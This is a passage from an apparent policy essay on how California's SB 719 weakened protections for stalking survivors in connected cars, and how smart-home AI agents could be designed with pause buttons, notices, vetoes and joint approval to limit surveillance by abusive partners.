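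The car law was meant to give drivers two further protections. From 1 July 2026, existing cars that could receive the necessary update would have to let the driver turn off location access from inside the car. From 2028, cars would have to show when somebody outside had accessed their location or controls. In June 2026, carmakers told the legislature that they couldn't meet the July deadline. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers Warn Vehicle Sales in California at Risk Without Immediate Action* (2026) warned that sales might have to stop. The Consumer Federation of California replied that the delay would "put women at risk of harm, period", Davis Vanguard (2026) reported. The governor signed SB 719 on 30 June.

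Cars from model year 2027 or earlier now need the switch by July 2027. Cars from model years 2028 to 2030 must get it as soon as practicable after sale, and all cars need it from model year 2031. Before 2031, a carmaker doesn't have to provide the switch if it is technologically infeasible.

SB 719 dropped the duty to show when somebody outside has accessed the car, as Carscoops' *Automakers Warn California's Stalking-Victim Law Could Freeze New Car Sales July 1* (2026) pointed out. From model year 2031, a car will only have to show whether location access is enabled. A light that is always on tells a driver that someone could be following her, but not when someone has checked her location, such as during a visit to her lawyer. The bill's author told the committee that it removed no safety requirement, which is hard to accept given this change.

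SB 719 also limits the law to vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of 6,000 pounds or less. The committee's analysis, *SB 719 (Cabaldon)* (2026), describes this as an exemption for commercial vehicles, but the limit also excludes many family pickups and large SUVs.

Another change matters more for AI agents. The law used to cover any capability the carmaker provided for getting data from a car or sending it commands. It now covers only a mobile app provided by the carmaker or on its behalf. An agent that an ex-husband connected through Tesla's Fleet API is not such an app. Tesla might still disconnect the agent when it removes his account, and a court might read the definition generously, but the law no longer clearly requires Tesla to disconnect it. SB 50 defines an account more broadly, to include any "other means" of getting access to a device, but it doesn't apply to carmakers.

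A federal bill would extend the two-day rule for cars to survivors across the United States. It is part of the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which a House committee sent to the full House in May, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote*. Consumer Reports expected Congress to include the act in a larger transport law. In Australia, eSafety's *Design failures make smart cars a new weapon for violent partners* calls on carmakers to provide emergency lockouts and safe account transfers.

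### Fast removal and false claims

A procedure for quickly removing abusers can also remove innocent people. California's two laws handle this risk differently. SB 50 requires exclusive possession of the device and evidence of abuse, though not a conviction. These requirements make false claims difficult, but they also exclude a woman who still lives with her abuser, because she can't show that the thermostat is hers alone.

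The car law doesn't require evidence of abuse. If both partners' names are on the title, either can apparently have the other's access removed, and an abuser could apply first. A court order giving one partner the car overrides a joint title, but the victim would need time to get one. If only the abuser's name is on the title, the victim can't apply without a court order.

How much proof to require depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, H the harm of leaving an abuser connected, and C the harm of cutting off an innocent person. Cutting off access is the better choice when

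p × H > (1 − p) × C

If H is ten times C, this holds whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. That threshold seems right for a car's location, because an innocent spouse loses little by no longer seeing the car on a map. For a front door, though, the two harms might be equal if a false claim could leave someone outside their own home on a freezing night. The claim would then have to be more likely true than not.

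This suggests separating the power to stop remote access from the power to take control. Any adult in the home or car could immediately pause remote viewing by pressing a button on the device, without proving anything. A liar would gain little, because the pause wouldn't give them control of the device. Permanently removing someone's access, or changing who can open the door, would still require evidence.

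The switch that California requires in cars works much like this. A carmaker can ask the driver for a phone number linked to the account but no other proof, and it must not alert the account holder when the driver uses the switch. A car thief could use it too, and carmakers have raised concerns about theft prevention. But the law's definition of location access excludes the carmaker's own access, so the company may still be able to help the police find the car. The harder problem is that an abuser will probably guess why the car has disappeared from his map.

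### Notices, vetoes and joint approval

A visible signal may be the only protection that works for guests and passengers, who have no account. A camera could show a different light when an agent reads its footage, and a screen in the hall could list who had asked the agent about whom. These signals don't let anyone refuse, but a guest who notices one can at least ask the host to turn the camera off.

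A personal veto would let each resident forbid the agent to report on them. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) designed a shared home agent in workshops with its future users, one of whom wanted to lock settings so that a sister couldn't change them. Thirty-six users rated the finished prototype 4.2 out of 5 for usability and helpfulness, but they didn't rate how it settled arguments. Leaving one person out of a video summary is much harder than locking a lamp's settings, because the system has to recognise her face in order to ignore her, so a resident who wanted less surveillance would first have to give the platform a picture of herself.

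Limits on questions avoid that problem. The platform could let an agent answer only from records that the person asking is allowed to see, and could restrict questions about another adult to a short list, such as whether they are home. Ordinary code should enforce these limits, given the leaks that Yang and colleagues found. The platform would also have to know who is asking, which is difficult when several people talk to the same speaker. Even "Is she home?" can be dangerous when certain people ask it, so each adult should be able to remove it from the list.

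Joint approval would require two adults to agree before an agent could use an indoor camera or a lock. It would have protected the father in the after-school example. Requiring it for every use would be unworkable, because five flatmates would rarely all answer in time, and a couple couldn't let the plumber in while one of them was on a plane. It is more realistic to ask for both approvals when someone connects the agent, and again if its access grows.

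In an abusive home, joint approval may be useless or even harmful. An abuser can pressure his partner into tapping "Approve", and eSafety's *From smart cars to tracking devices* states that sharing under threat is not consent. If the system also needs two approvals to disconnect the agent, he can block her from disconnecting it. Requiring two people to start the sharing and only one to stop it would work for a camera in the hall. But under that rule he could also switch off a doorbell camera that she installed to record him when he comes to the house after they separate, for as long as he remained on the account.
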